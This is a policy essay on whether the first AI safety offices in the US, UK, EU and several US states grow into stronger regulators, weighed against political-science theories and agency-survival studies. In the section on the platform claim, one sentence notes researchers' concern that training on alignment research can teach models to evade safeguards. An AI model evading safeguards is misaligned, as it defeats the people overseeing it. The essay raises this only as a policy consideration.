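# Do the Offices Created by Early AI Laws Become a Base for Stronger Oversight?

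## What state capacity means and what the first AI measures set up

The US Department of Commerce has a small office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in 2025, and CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after "super intelligence" had become the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes both its agreements with developers and the standards it helps to write as voluntary.

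The US centre has therefore outlasted a change of president without gaining any power over the companies whose models it tests. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington but notes that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to them.

Other governments took similar first steps. Britain opened a testing institute in 2023 and the European Union an AI Office in 2024. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious safety incidents to a state agency. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves the heavier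 duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither New York's law nor California's requires a regulator to approve a model before release. Supporters of such measures often argue that a weak law can lead to a stronger one if it leaves a working office behind.

### Four parts of state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, divides it into legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and "implementation muscle". For AI offices, it is more useful to divide it into expertise, information, money and legal authority. Information is listed separately because developers hold most of what a government would want to know about a new model, including what went wrong with it inside the company, until they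 share it. The list leaves out implementation, which is what an office manages to do with these four.

An office can have one of these and lack the rest. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. The US centre is part of that department, and by Transformer's account it seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The centre's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet the decision came out of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results appear to have had little effect on it. The centre had expertise and, in this instance, information, but no rule gave its findings weight in the decision.

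New York has done nearly the reverse. From 1 January 2027, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports within 72 hours and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks that large developers see in their internal use of their models. The RAISE Act charges those developers proportionate shares of the office's running costs. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act also lets the office make rules. The statute therefore provides information, money and authority, but the department is a financial regulator and will have to hire people with the expertise to judge the developers' risk summaries.

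Money is the easiest part to count. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US centre in fiscal 2026, and Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. Watney estimates that a centre able to do the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost roughly $84 million a year. The British institute already has a budget of about that size. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts it at slightly more than one-sixth, mostly because only Transformer counts the loan.

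Two further properties of the office are independence, its freedom to reach and publish findings unwelcome to its superiors or the industry, and durability, its chance of surviving an election or a hostile minister. The US centre has shown some durability, but its independence is in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to two presidential appointees. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed people. Critics quoted there fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring it attention and perhaps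 a larger budget, so it could gain in those respects while losing independence.

### The platform claim and its rivals

The platform claim is that an office created by a weak first measure makes a stronger later rule more likely or better designed. Watney makes a similar argument based on uncertainty. He writes that two or three years ago, people in AI safety agreed that models should be trained on alignment research so that they would learn what humans want from them. The emerging view is that they should not be, because the same material can teach a model to evade safeguards. A legislature that had written the earlier view into law would now have a bad law. Watney therefore favors building offices that can learn, and having them ready when a crisis suddenly makes legislation possible. He quotes the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who want governments to "have the institutional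 capacity" to make important decisions well when the time comes.

An existing office could make a new rule more likely or make it better designed, and evidence for one effect is not automatically evidence for the other. The office might make a rule more likely because legislators have somewhere to put the new power and officials who can ask for it. It might also have no effect on whether a rule passes, which could depend entirely on a disaster or an election, but still improve the drafting.

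The office may instead be hollowed out, meaning that it keeps its legal existence but loses staff, money, independence or part of its task. ABC News describes several signs of this at the US centre in November 2026: departures, no permanent leader since the last one resigned after a few months, and an end to published research, though the centre's website still carried an assessment of a Chinese model released that June. The hollowing is partial at most. Sources told Transformer in the summer that testing continued as before.

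A stronger agency may also bypass an office, as happened over Mythos and Fable. Counting budget or staff would miss this, because a bypassed office can keep both. Bypass also weakens the platform claim, because in that episode the government took strong action and the testing office contributed little to it.

The remaining danger is that the office becomes a reason to do no more. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would treat a developer as having met its safety requirements if the developer signs a suitable agreement with a federal agency, so much would depend on what counts as suitable. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would give existing federal programmes a legal footing and override state AI laws for three years, trading rules for institutions.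 New York's RAISE Act guards against this danger by letting developers report incidents under a federal scheme instead of the state's only where the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter, and the New York office still gets copies.

### Legal footing and money

How easily any of this can happen depends on who created the office. A president can create or direct work by executive order, and the next president can cancel the order with a signature, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. The US centre survived because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision, and the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose to change that decision rather than withdraw it.

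A department can reshape an office that exists by the department's own decision. In its 2025 statement on the new name, the Department of Commerce promised that the old institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. The office's tasks changed less than the department's tone. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the core mission continuing under a new name and urged lawmakers to supply the resources and authority. The centre's current list of duties opens with nearly the same items as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI", which suggests that a change of name is poor evidence of a change in duties.

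Codifying an office gives it a basis in statute, which only another statute can remove. This protects the office's existence but does not necessarily give it power. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the centre in law and let its director decide whether to publish evaluations, subject to NIST's usual review. It would also deny the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and would end the arrangement after five years. One clause would limit the centre's use as a base for stronger oversight by barring federal and state governments from using what a company tells the centre to regulate that company's related activity. Staff would still learn from the testing, and the clause would not stop Congress from drawing on their general advice. But the most valuable information such an office collects, detailed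 evidence about particular developers, could not support a rule against those developers unless Congress changed the law again.

A statute does not supply money either. US budgeting separates authorisation, the law that sets up a programme and may permit a level of spending, from appropriation, the law that provides the funds. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that each can exist without the other. Congress can therefore hollow out an agency without voting to abolish it, by authorising a sum and then appropriating less, or nothing. The agency's legal duties remain in force even when it cannot afford to perform them.

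Congress also often appropriates money without a current authorisation. House and Senate rules separate the two steps, but members can waive those rules, and an appropriation passed without prior authorisation is still legally valid. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 spending authorisations that had expired before 2026 and linked 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for that year. Saturno notes that an executive order by itself does not count as a valid authorisation in the House.

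The US centre received its appropriation for fiscal 2026 although Congress had never passed a law establishing it. A bill to establish it in law would authorise $20 million a year, but this would only permit the funding, and the appropriations committees could still decline to provide it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill unanimously in June, and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts, but withdrew both proposals. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the centre's legal basis would lapse nine months before the end of the last year for which the bill permits funding.

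### The bodies compared

The offices created or enlarged by the first AI measures stand on quite different footings.

| Body | Year | Legal basis | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | 2023 | Commerce Department decision | Test models under voluntary agreements |
| UK institute (AI Security Institute) | 2023 | Government decision | Test models and research their risks |
| European AI Office | 2024 | European Commission decision, with powers under the EU's AI Act | Supervise developers of general-purpose models |
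| California Office of Emergency Services | 2025 | State statute; existing agency | Receive incident reports |
| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | 2026 | State statute; new office | Receive reports and make rules |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 2026 | State statute; existing agency | Receive audit and incident reports |

For the states, the year given is the year the statute took its final form. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, California's law dates from September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Only New York created a new office. California and Illinois relied on their emergency services agencies, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names that state's agency in its definitions. The Illinois agency will receive incident reports, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI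 Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must also send it the results of independent audits.

### What would count as evidence

An office's survival proves little about the platform claim, because an office can last for decades without contributing to any stronger rule. Evidence for the claim has to connect the office to a later, stronger rule. Legislators might give the existing office the new power, the rule might draw on methods and incident data that the office gathered, or its staff's advice might visibly change the text. Evidence against the claim would include budgets that shrink after the first year, strong rules that are assigned to another agency and make no use of the office's work, and laws that cite the office as grounds for an exemption. Strong rules in places that never had such an office would also count against the claim, since they would suggest that the first step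 was unnecessary.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the state's new office to set binding minimum standards for developers' safety plans by July 2028 and to review them every year in light of new science and reported incidents. If it passes, an office created by a weaker law will be responsible for a stronger rule. The bill is still in committee, however, and the office's experience can't have prompted it, because Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May 2026, more than seven months before the law creating the office takes effect. Gounardes also sponsored the original RAISE Act, and may have wanted binding standards all along. At most, the bill would show that it is convenient to give new powers to an office already named in law. A better test of whether the office's experience leads to stronger rules will begin in January 2028, when it must start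 reporting every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including any changes to the law that it recommends.

California provides a rough comparison. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. They differ in the kind of office that receives these documents. If dedicated staff, fees and rulemaking power matter as much as the platform claim implies, New York should tighten its rules sooner or more competently than California. The comparison is limited to two states with different politics, and a federal override could end it before it yields a result.

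## Theories of why a new office grows or withers

It will be years before New York and California can be usefully compared, but political scientists have long studied why some agencies gain power after their founding while others lose it. Most of their cases are American and much older than AI, such as a forestry bureau, a railroad commission and a pension scheme. Five of their theories are relevant to a small technical office, and they differ over whose choices matter most: those of the office's officials, the legislators who give them room to act, the groups that come to depend on the office, the opponents who helped to write its founding law, or the industry it oversees.

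### Reputation and allies

In 1905 Congress moved the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to the Agriculture Department, where Gifford Pinchot ran the forestry bureau. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had denounced the plan two years earlier and called the bureau a fraud. Pinchot won over some of the committee members who had voted with Cannon, and then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act had not provided for. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter opens *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) with this episode because it does not fit the usual account, in which officials carry out what legislators decide.

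Carpenter calls Pinchot's position bureaucratic autonomy. Officials have it when they act on their own wishes and politicians and organised interests defer to them despite preferring something else. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require broad legal powers. Politicians defer because ignoring the agency would hurt them politically.

To win such deference, an agency needs a reputation, grounded in real ability, for doing something that no other body can do, since politicians who can easily find an alternative have no need to defer. It also needs allies in several camps, so that no single party or interest can cut off its support. Pinchot's supporters included women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade, which had little else in common. His bureau also mailed more than nine million circulars a year. Officials in the successful departments usually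 began with small experimental programmes, built local support for them, and used the results to ask for more.

The Interior Department had far more formal power and did worse. It distributed billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, and from 1902 it had more than $100 million to spend on irrigating the West. Its Reclamation Service squandered the irrigation money, and about a decade later Congress subjected every project to outside review. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, also struggled with its duties. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railroads' assets. The job doubled the commission's size, and politicians expected it to take ten years, but even the crudest estimates didn't arrive until 1933. Congress also made the commission plan railroad mergers, and from 1926 to 1928 the commission asked every year to be relieved of the task. These cases count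 against the idea that a new office should collect duties as fast as possible, because a duty it can't perform damages the reputation it needs.

The theory implies that an AI testing office will grow if its staff can find dangers that nobody else can, and if people as different as generals, developers and consumer advocates want the findings. A small office can still grow, since the Department of Agriculture was among the smallest departments of its time. There would be no reason to defer to the office if an intelligence agency or the developers' own testers could supply the same results. In the 2026 decision on Anthropic's models, the president's advisers could apparently set aside the US centre's tests with little consequence, so by Carpenter's definition the centre had expertise but not autonomy.

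An article in American Affairs objects that autonomy is better understood as a test of an agency's capacity than as its source. The objection is fair up to a point, and Carpenter himself grounds reputation in ability. In practice, it means that an office can't set out to become autonomous. It has to do useful work first and hope that people notice. But the political scientist Richard Bensel concludes from Carpenter's later book on the Food and Drug Administration, *Reputation and Power*, that the agency's reputation first gave it autonomy and then took it away, because people expected ever more of the agency.

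### Why an official would learn the job

Carpenter's account requires able officials, and an office can't acquire them just by saying it has them. In an invented example, an official at a testing office could spend a year learning to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The effort is a burden of 30 to her, in arbitrary units, and the knowledge is worth 100 if she is still in the job and somebody acts on what she finds. With a 0.9 chance of staying and a 0.5 chance of being heeded, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, which exceeds 30, so she learns. If her chance of staying is only 0.5, the expected value is 25 and she doesn't.

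She needs both some job security and some chance of being heeded to justify the year of study. If she were certain to keep the post but had only a 0.2 chance of being heeded, the study would be worth 20, too little to justify it. With a 0.5 chance of being heeded, she would need a better than 0.6 chance of keeping the post.

The example simplifies the formal model in *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007), in which a legislature and an official interact over two periods. The legislature sets the official's discretion, or how far she may move policy from a default. The outcome is the policy she picks plus a random shock. If she has invested in expertise, she learns the size of the shock before she picks. Jobs outside government pay better. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while "slackers" care only about pay.

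Slackers leave after the first period without investing in expertise. Zealots invest if they are likely to keep their jobs and the legislature will give them more discretion in return. Discretion is therefore a reward that only zealots value. So a legislature can have expert officials with strong views of their own, or no expert officials. It can't have the neutral experts whom civil-service reformers hoped for unless the officials happen to want exactly what the legislature wants.

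The worked example uses the chance that a tester is heeded as a loose stand-in for discretion. Testers at an advisory office set no policy, so their influence depends on whether a minister, a regulator or a company acts on their results. The incentive is similar, though, because a tester whose reports go unread has little reason to get better at writing them.

Gailmard and Patty also describe a downward spiral in which short tenure discourages learning, ignorant officials get less discretion, and less discretion discourages learning further. An office could lose its expertise this way even if its budget stayed intact. Their model yields no expert staff when jobs are very insecure, when expertise is too hard to acquire, when outside pay is far higher, or when officials' views differ too much from the legislature's. It also yields none when nearly every recruit is a zealot, because each can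 then leave the learning to a successor. Uncertainty about a policy's effects, which is high for frontier AI, encourages expertise, because a legislature that can easily foresee those effects has no reason to grant discretion in return for expertise.

The argument covers only skills that lose some of their value outside the job. Other employers already pay for much of what a model tester knows, so people have a reason to learn it anyway. Knowledge of how a government department reaches decisions, or of secret information about threats, transfers less easily. Gailmard and Patty's results still hold if only part of an official's expertise is tied to the post. For AI offices, the model is therefore probably more useful for explaining whether skilled people stay than whether they acquire skills. It implies that higher government pay makes experts more likely to stay, which gives some support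 to Obernolte's withdrawn proposal to lift the cap on specially paid experts at the US centre.

Presidents can weaken the incentive without dismissing anyone. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models a president who moves policymaking into the White House. In the model, officials who care about policy lose motivation, and some quit rather than carry out policies they dislike. Moderates are the most likely to leave, since more extreme officials may prefer to wait for the next president. When the White House alternates between extremes, the agency is left with extremists and slackers. This is a reason to track which officials leave the US centre, as well as how many.

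The platform claim's supporters hope that an expert office will be ready when a crisis makes legislation possible. Clark and Patty (2020), in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, give a reason to doubt that it will be. Keeping experts often means giving unelected officials a say over policy, and an elected government may prefer to control policy now and lose some experts. The loss goes unnoticed until a disaster arrives. As with the other formal models, this conclusion is deduced from assumptions about what politicians and officials want. The model shows why an office could decay in quiet years, but not how often this happens.

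### Groups that come to depend on a measure

Research on policy feedback focuses on the people a policy affects rather than on officials. A new policy can change politics by creating groups that will fight to keep it. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) starts from a 1993 essay by Paul Pierson, who distinguished two effects. Policies give people resources, which they then organise to defend, and change how people see their interests and their place in society. Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, is the standard example of success. It was running within a year of its passage, and its recipients soon saw it as something they were entitled to.

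Thinly spread benefits produce no such defenders. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test intensive aid in about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread the same money so widely that 227 congressional districts were eligible. Nobody received enough to care about the programme, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later. Benefits that arrive late can also leave a programme with too little support. Social Security began to collect payroll taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942, and Congress had to bring the date forward to 1940 and raise the payments to strengthen support for the programme.

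AI safety offices look badly placed by this standard. If they work, everyone is slightly safer from a rare disaster, but voters can't see the accidents that were prevented. The costs fall immediately on a few rich companies. Patashnik and Zelizer acknowledge that measures with diffuse benefits can last, as the Clean Air Act did. This usually happens when the measure changes institutions to favour the general interest or gives some service provider an income worth defending. Illinois may have done the second by requiring independent audits, because audit firms will earn money from the law and so have a reason to oppose its repeal.

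Such supporters may want the office only in its current form. A developer that finds voluntary government testing useful could lobby for the testing office's budget and against giving it power to block a release. Policy feedback is therefore a better explanation for an office surviving than for it growing stronger, and the platform claim requires offices to grow stronger.

Even survival is uncertain. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows a set of major American reforms after their passage. Kelman's review of the book, *How to sustain reforms* (2008), reports that most were badly weakened or nearly wiped out, often without being repealed. In what Patashnik calls smothering, a reform remains law but is surrounded by new policies that defeat its purpose. The reforms most likely to last changed institutions or the way policy was made. Airline deregulation, for instance, abolished the board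 that had shielded airlines from competition, so the industry had no friendly agency to return to.

Feedback can also weaken support for a measure. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will later build support or undermine itself. A clear example of a law that undermined itself is the 1988 act that added prescription drugs to Medicare and charged better-off retirees up to $800 for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every retiree would pay the full amount, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. New York's fees on large developers will start a similar dispute over who pays and for what, though the payers will be far fewer and better informed.

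Measures passed in a crisis are also easier to attack once the crisis is over, which matters for anyone who hopes to legislate after an AI disaster. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crash, to argue in good times that it was no longer needed. They also acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied cases in which feedback appeared, so they know much more about what it can do than about when it will occur.

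### Weakness written into the law

Terry Moe, another political scientist, starts with the bargaining over the founding law. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote in a 1989 chapter, as quoted on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' summaries. The groups that want an agency seldom have the votes to create it alone, so they let opponents influence its structure. Opponents who can't stop the agency will ask for one that is slow, small or easy to challenge.

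Supporters also restrain the agency. They know they may lose the next election, so they bind it with detailed rules to keep their successors from using it for other purposes. Wikisum's notes on Moe's 1990 essay single out two pressures, compromise and uncertainty about future control. Together, these can produce an agency poorly designed for its job.

Moe was arguing against Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who held that the winners of a legislative fight can write procedures that keep their side influential long afterwards. Patashnik and Zelizer think this overstates what winners can do. They write that losers often get some of the structure they wanted into the law, and that later decisions can undo the founders' design. This supports Moe's mechanism, but it is a judgment from reading many cases, not a count.

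The limits in H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify the US centre, fit Moe's theory. The bill gives the centre no rulemaking power and a five-year life, and it bars the use of companies' disclosures to regulate them. These limits may have been concessions that secured the committee's unanimous vote. They could equally have come from the bill's supporters, who may have wanted developers to talk freely, or from NIST's practice of measuring things and mostly leaving regulation to others. Only drafts, testimony or the recollections of those involved could show who asked for each limit.

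Moe's argument implies that codification carries a risk for offices created by executive decision, like the US centre and the UK institute. Opponents had no chance to weaken these offices through legislative bargaining when they were created, but a bill to codify them would provide one. An office that seeks a secure basis in law may get it along with statutory bans on certain activities.

### Ageing and capture

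In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Marver Bernstein described regulatory commissions as passing through four stages: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. During gestation, a long campaign against some abuse leads to the creation of a commission. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and faces a well-organised industry. Then the public loses interest, and the mature commission settles into a comfortable working relationship with the companies. In old age it mainly protects them, until a scandal sets off a new campaign.

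Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, trace part of the inspiration for capture theory to an 1892 letter. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected it to lean further towards the railroads as it aged and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The fear that a weak AI office will become a reason to do no more follows similar reasoning. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a forecast by an interested party and proves nothing about what the commission later did.

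In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves them from the start, rather than coming to serve them as an agency ages. His article became the standard reference for capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

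Later writers have challenged both the history and the evidence behind the life-cycle theory. According to a review by Wallach, the historian William Novak rejects the assumption that the founders of American regulation gave no thought to corporate influence, since the conflict between public and private interests was central whenever they set up a commission. In the thesis *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) used the budgets of several agencies to test rival explanations. His results, which he called tentative, ruled out the theory that age by itself weakens an agency. In the model they supported, producers dominate an agency when voters stop rewarding politicians for caring about the issue, and a captured agency can revive when voters start rewarding them again.

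Six years after his book, Bernstein himself complained in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that scholars "freely generalized" about capture and seldom studied any agency in depth. He suggested that safety regulators were a special case, because no company wants to build an unsafe reactor and companies and regulators largely agree on the goal. He also thought that a regulator does better when it controls a few producers than when it oversees thousands of distributors. His example was vaccines, which the National Institutes of Health then controlled at the point of manufacture. AI offices share both advantages to some degree, since only a handful of developers train frontier models and none of them wants to be blamed for an attack. Developers have less in common with regulators when a delay would let a rival take the market.

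Bernstein also noted that regulation and promotion are hard to separate while a technology is still changing quickly. A testing office that works closely with developers may just be learning how the technology works, so closeness is poor evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test, under which anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, in which the rules still do some good.

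Some fear that the US centre will soften its findings to please developers. Confirming that it had done so would require all three parts of that proof. If White House staff changed a finding for their own reasons, the centre would have lost independence without being captured.

### Where Carpenter and Moe part

The theories overlap on what an office needs to grow. Its skilled staff must expect to stay, and someone with power must act on what they find. The office also needs supporters other than the companies it examines, and those supporters need a reason to keep caring after the initial excitement fades. Job security alone is not enough. Carpenter found that civil-service protection did not make agencies independent, and in Gailmard and Patty's model such protection achieves nothing without discretion.

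Carpenter and Moe disagree about how much the founding law settles. Carpenter argues that legislation cannot "hard-wire" what an agency will do, and he names Moe among the scholars he disagrees with. He thinks officials earn their freedom to act after the founding, sometimes by getting the law itself changed, as Pinchot did after first losing in Congress. Moe thinks the bargain at the founding puts limits on the agency that its later performance might not remove. A supporter of AI oversight who believes Carpenter should therefore accept a weak office and staff it well, while one who believes Moe should fight over every clause and might refuse a bad bargain.

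Both could be right about different laws. The 1905 act did not provide for Pinchot's fees, but it evidently left room for him to charge them. A law that expressly forbids an office to make rules leaves much less room, and a good reputation would then help the office only if it persuaded legislators to amend the law. On this reading, a new office is better off with a founding law that is silent on further powers than with one that lists many modest powers and ends with a prohibition.

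We can't tell from theory alone which pattern is more common. Carpenter chose three departments that all survived the period he studied, so we can't learn from his book how many small bureaus built good reputations and disappeared anyway. A skilled AI testing office with few powers also fits both accounts in its first years. It could be like Pinchot's bureau before 1905, or it could be an agency that its opponents have already kept weak. Telling them apart requires either waiting or counting many agencies, including those that no longer exist.

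## Statistical studies of how long agencies survive

For most of the twentieth century, scholars of American government assumed that a federal office, once open, stays open. Herbert Kaufman tested this assumption in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the federal bodies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of about 175 bodies that existed in 1923, 27 (15%) had gone by 1973, an average of roughly one in 300 each year.

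Kaufman's comparison misses any body that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as the Bureau of Entomology and Plant Quarantine, which lasted from 1934 to 1953. If many offices close within a few years of opening, this omission makes government look far more durable than it is. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) quotes Kaufman's admission that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". He also looked only at bodies inside the executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

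Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed agencies from their creation. He used the US Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies, to track 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the Manual to list. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies (59%) had ceased to exist. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article gives 62%.

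Lewis used hazard rates, which here means the chance that an agency that has lasted until now will end in the coming year. If a government opens 100 offices, and ten close in the first year and nine in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 offices were left at the start of the second. An office still open when the study ends counts for the years it has survived, so researchers don't have to guess when it will close. Lewis's main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years and 251 deaths, an average of just under 4% a year. Kaufman's figures imply an annual rate less than a tenth as high.

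Part of the gap comes from how each study defined the end of an agency. Lewis treated an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when staff and some of the work carried on. Boin and his co-authors suspect that this inflated his count. For example, Lewis recorded a new agency when the National Archives moved into another agency in 1949, with a new name and added duties. Boin and his co-authors did not, because the director, staff and building stayed the same. Even by their stricter count, 47 of the 63 bodies founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term were gone by the end of 2007, and more than half of the 63 had lasted no longer than 12 years.

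Programmes last longer than the offices that run them. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied what happens to federal programmes after Congress enacts them. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that, among 2,059 programmes, in each of its first ten years a programme had about a 1% chance of being terminated outright and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially.

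| Study | What it followed | Period | Share ended | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | About 175 bodies in executive departments | 1923–1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 new agencies | 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.9% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 programmes | 1971–2003 | not given | 1% in the first decade |

The yearly rates for agencies are simple averages, which hide large differences between young and old agencies. The gap between agencies and programmes arises largely because Congress usually moves an abolished agency's work elsewhere. When it closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. Under the platform claim, such a closure could even count as a success if the agency's skilled staff and their methods moved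 to a stronger body along with the duties.

### The dangerous years

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency is most at risk just after its creation and grows safer as it gathers clients. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected a different pattern. Politicians know little about a new agency, and closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait for evidence, which tends to come from rare events such as scandals or disasters. In their model, the risk of closure starts at zero, rises as bad news comes in, and falls again once most of the poor performers have been closed.

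They tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out those that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. Agencies were about half as likely to be terminated in their first year as in their fifth, which counts against Downs. The age at which the risk peaks is much less certain. It is about five years in a plain graph of the data, two or five in one model, and up to twelve in others. The programmes that Berry, Burden and Howell studied also became safer after about a decade. The US centre and the UK institute both date from 2023, so they have already entered the risky period if the American pattern holds for them, though there is no British data here to test whether it does.

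Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large. This is surprising, because politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. But closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving its programmes and buying off its supporters. An administration short of cash may therefore prefer to keep an unwanted office open with fewer staff, though this is an inference that Carpenter and Lewis did not test.

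### Statutes and changes of party

Kaufman had found no difference between bodies created by statute and bodies created by executive action, but Lewis found that statutory bodies were about half as likely to end in any given year. Carpenter and Lewis then split executive action into its different forms. Compared with a body created by the president's executive order, a statutory body had about 65% less risk of ending, and a body created by departmental order about 30% less. The 30% figure is uncertain, because in one of their three main models it can't be reliably distinguished from no effect. The US centre belongs in the departmental group. On these estimates, it faces about twice the risk of a statutory body, but probably somewhat less than an office created by executive order.

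Among the New Deal bodies, the eight that began by executive or departmental order also had shorter lives, averaging 8.5 years against 31.3 for the rest. But legal origin had no statistically significant effect once Boin and his co-authors controlled for other features of the bodies. With only eight bodies in the group, this is weak evidence either way. Congress is also more likely to write a statute for an office that already has broad support, and the support may be what protects it. If so, codifying an office with little support might lower its risk by much less than half.

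In light of these studies, the five-year limit in H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify the US centre, looks less threatening. Temporary agencies in Lewis's data faced more than three times the usual hazard of termination, but they include bodies with a finite job, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which dealt with failed savings banks. The eleven New Deal bodies with an expiry clause still lasted 21.6 years on average. Boin and his co-authors found no significant link between such a clause and an early end. They speculate that a fixed end date may even protect an office, since opponents see little point in attacking one that is due to close anyway.

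An agency's risk of closure also rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because no one was in a position to block a closure. Lewis calculated that the risk more than tripled when full control passed from one party to the other.

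Friendly governments close agencies too. Of the New Deal bodies that were abolished, 83% ended while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress. Party is also a crude measure of hostility. Under Lewis's coding, President Trump would count as unfriendly to the US centre because it opened under President Biden, but Trump's commerce secretary kept it.

### Alive on paper

These studies all record whether a body exists, not what it can still do. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead". They set such cases aside, partly because they thought them rare and partly because they thought formal closure often follows.

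Changes in an agency's task are not rare. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, compared the official mission statements of 142 independent US agencies year by year from 1933 to 2011. They counted 1,029 minor changes and 153 major ones, meaning two or more alterations at once. Thirteen agencies changed their missions at least 20 times, and 42 never changed theirs.

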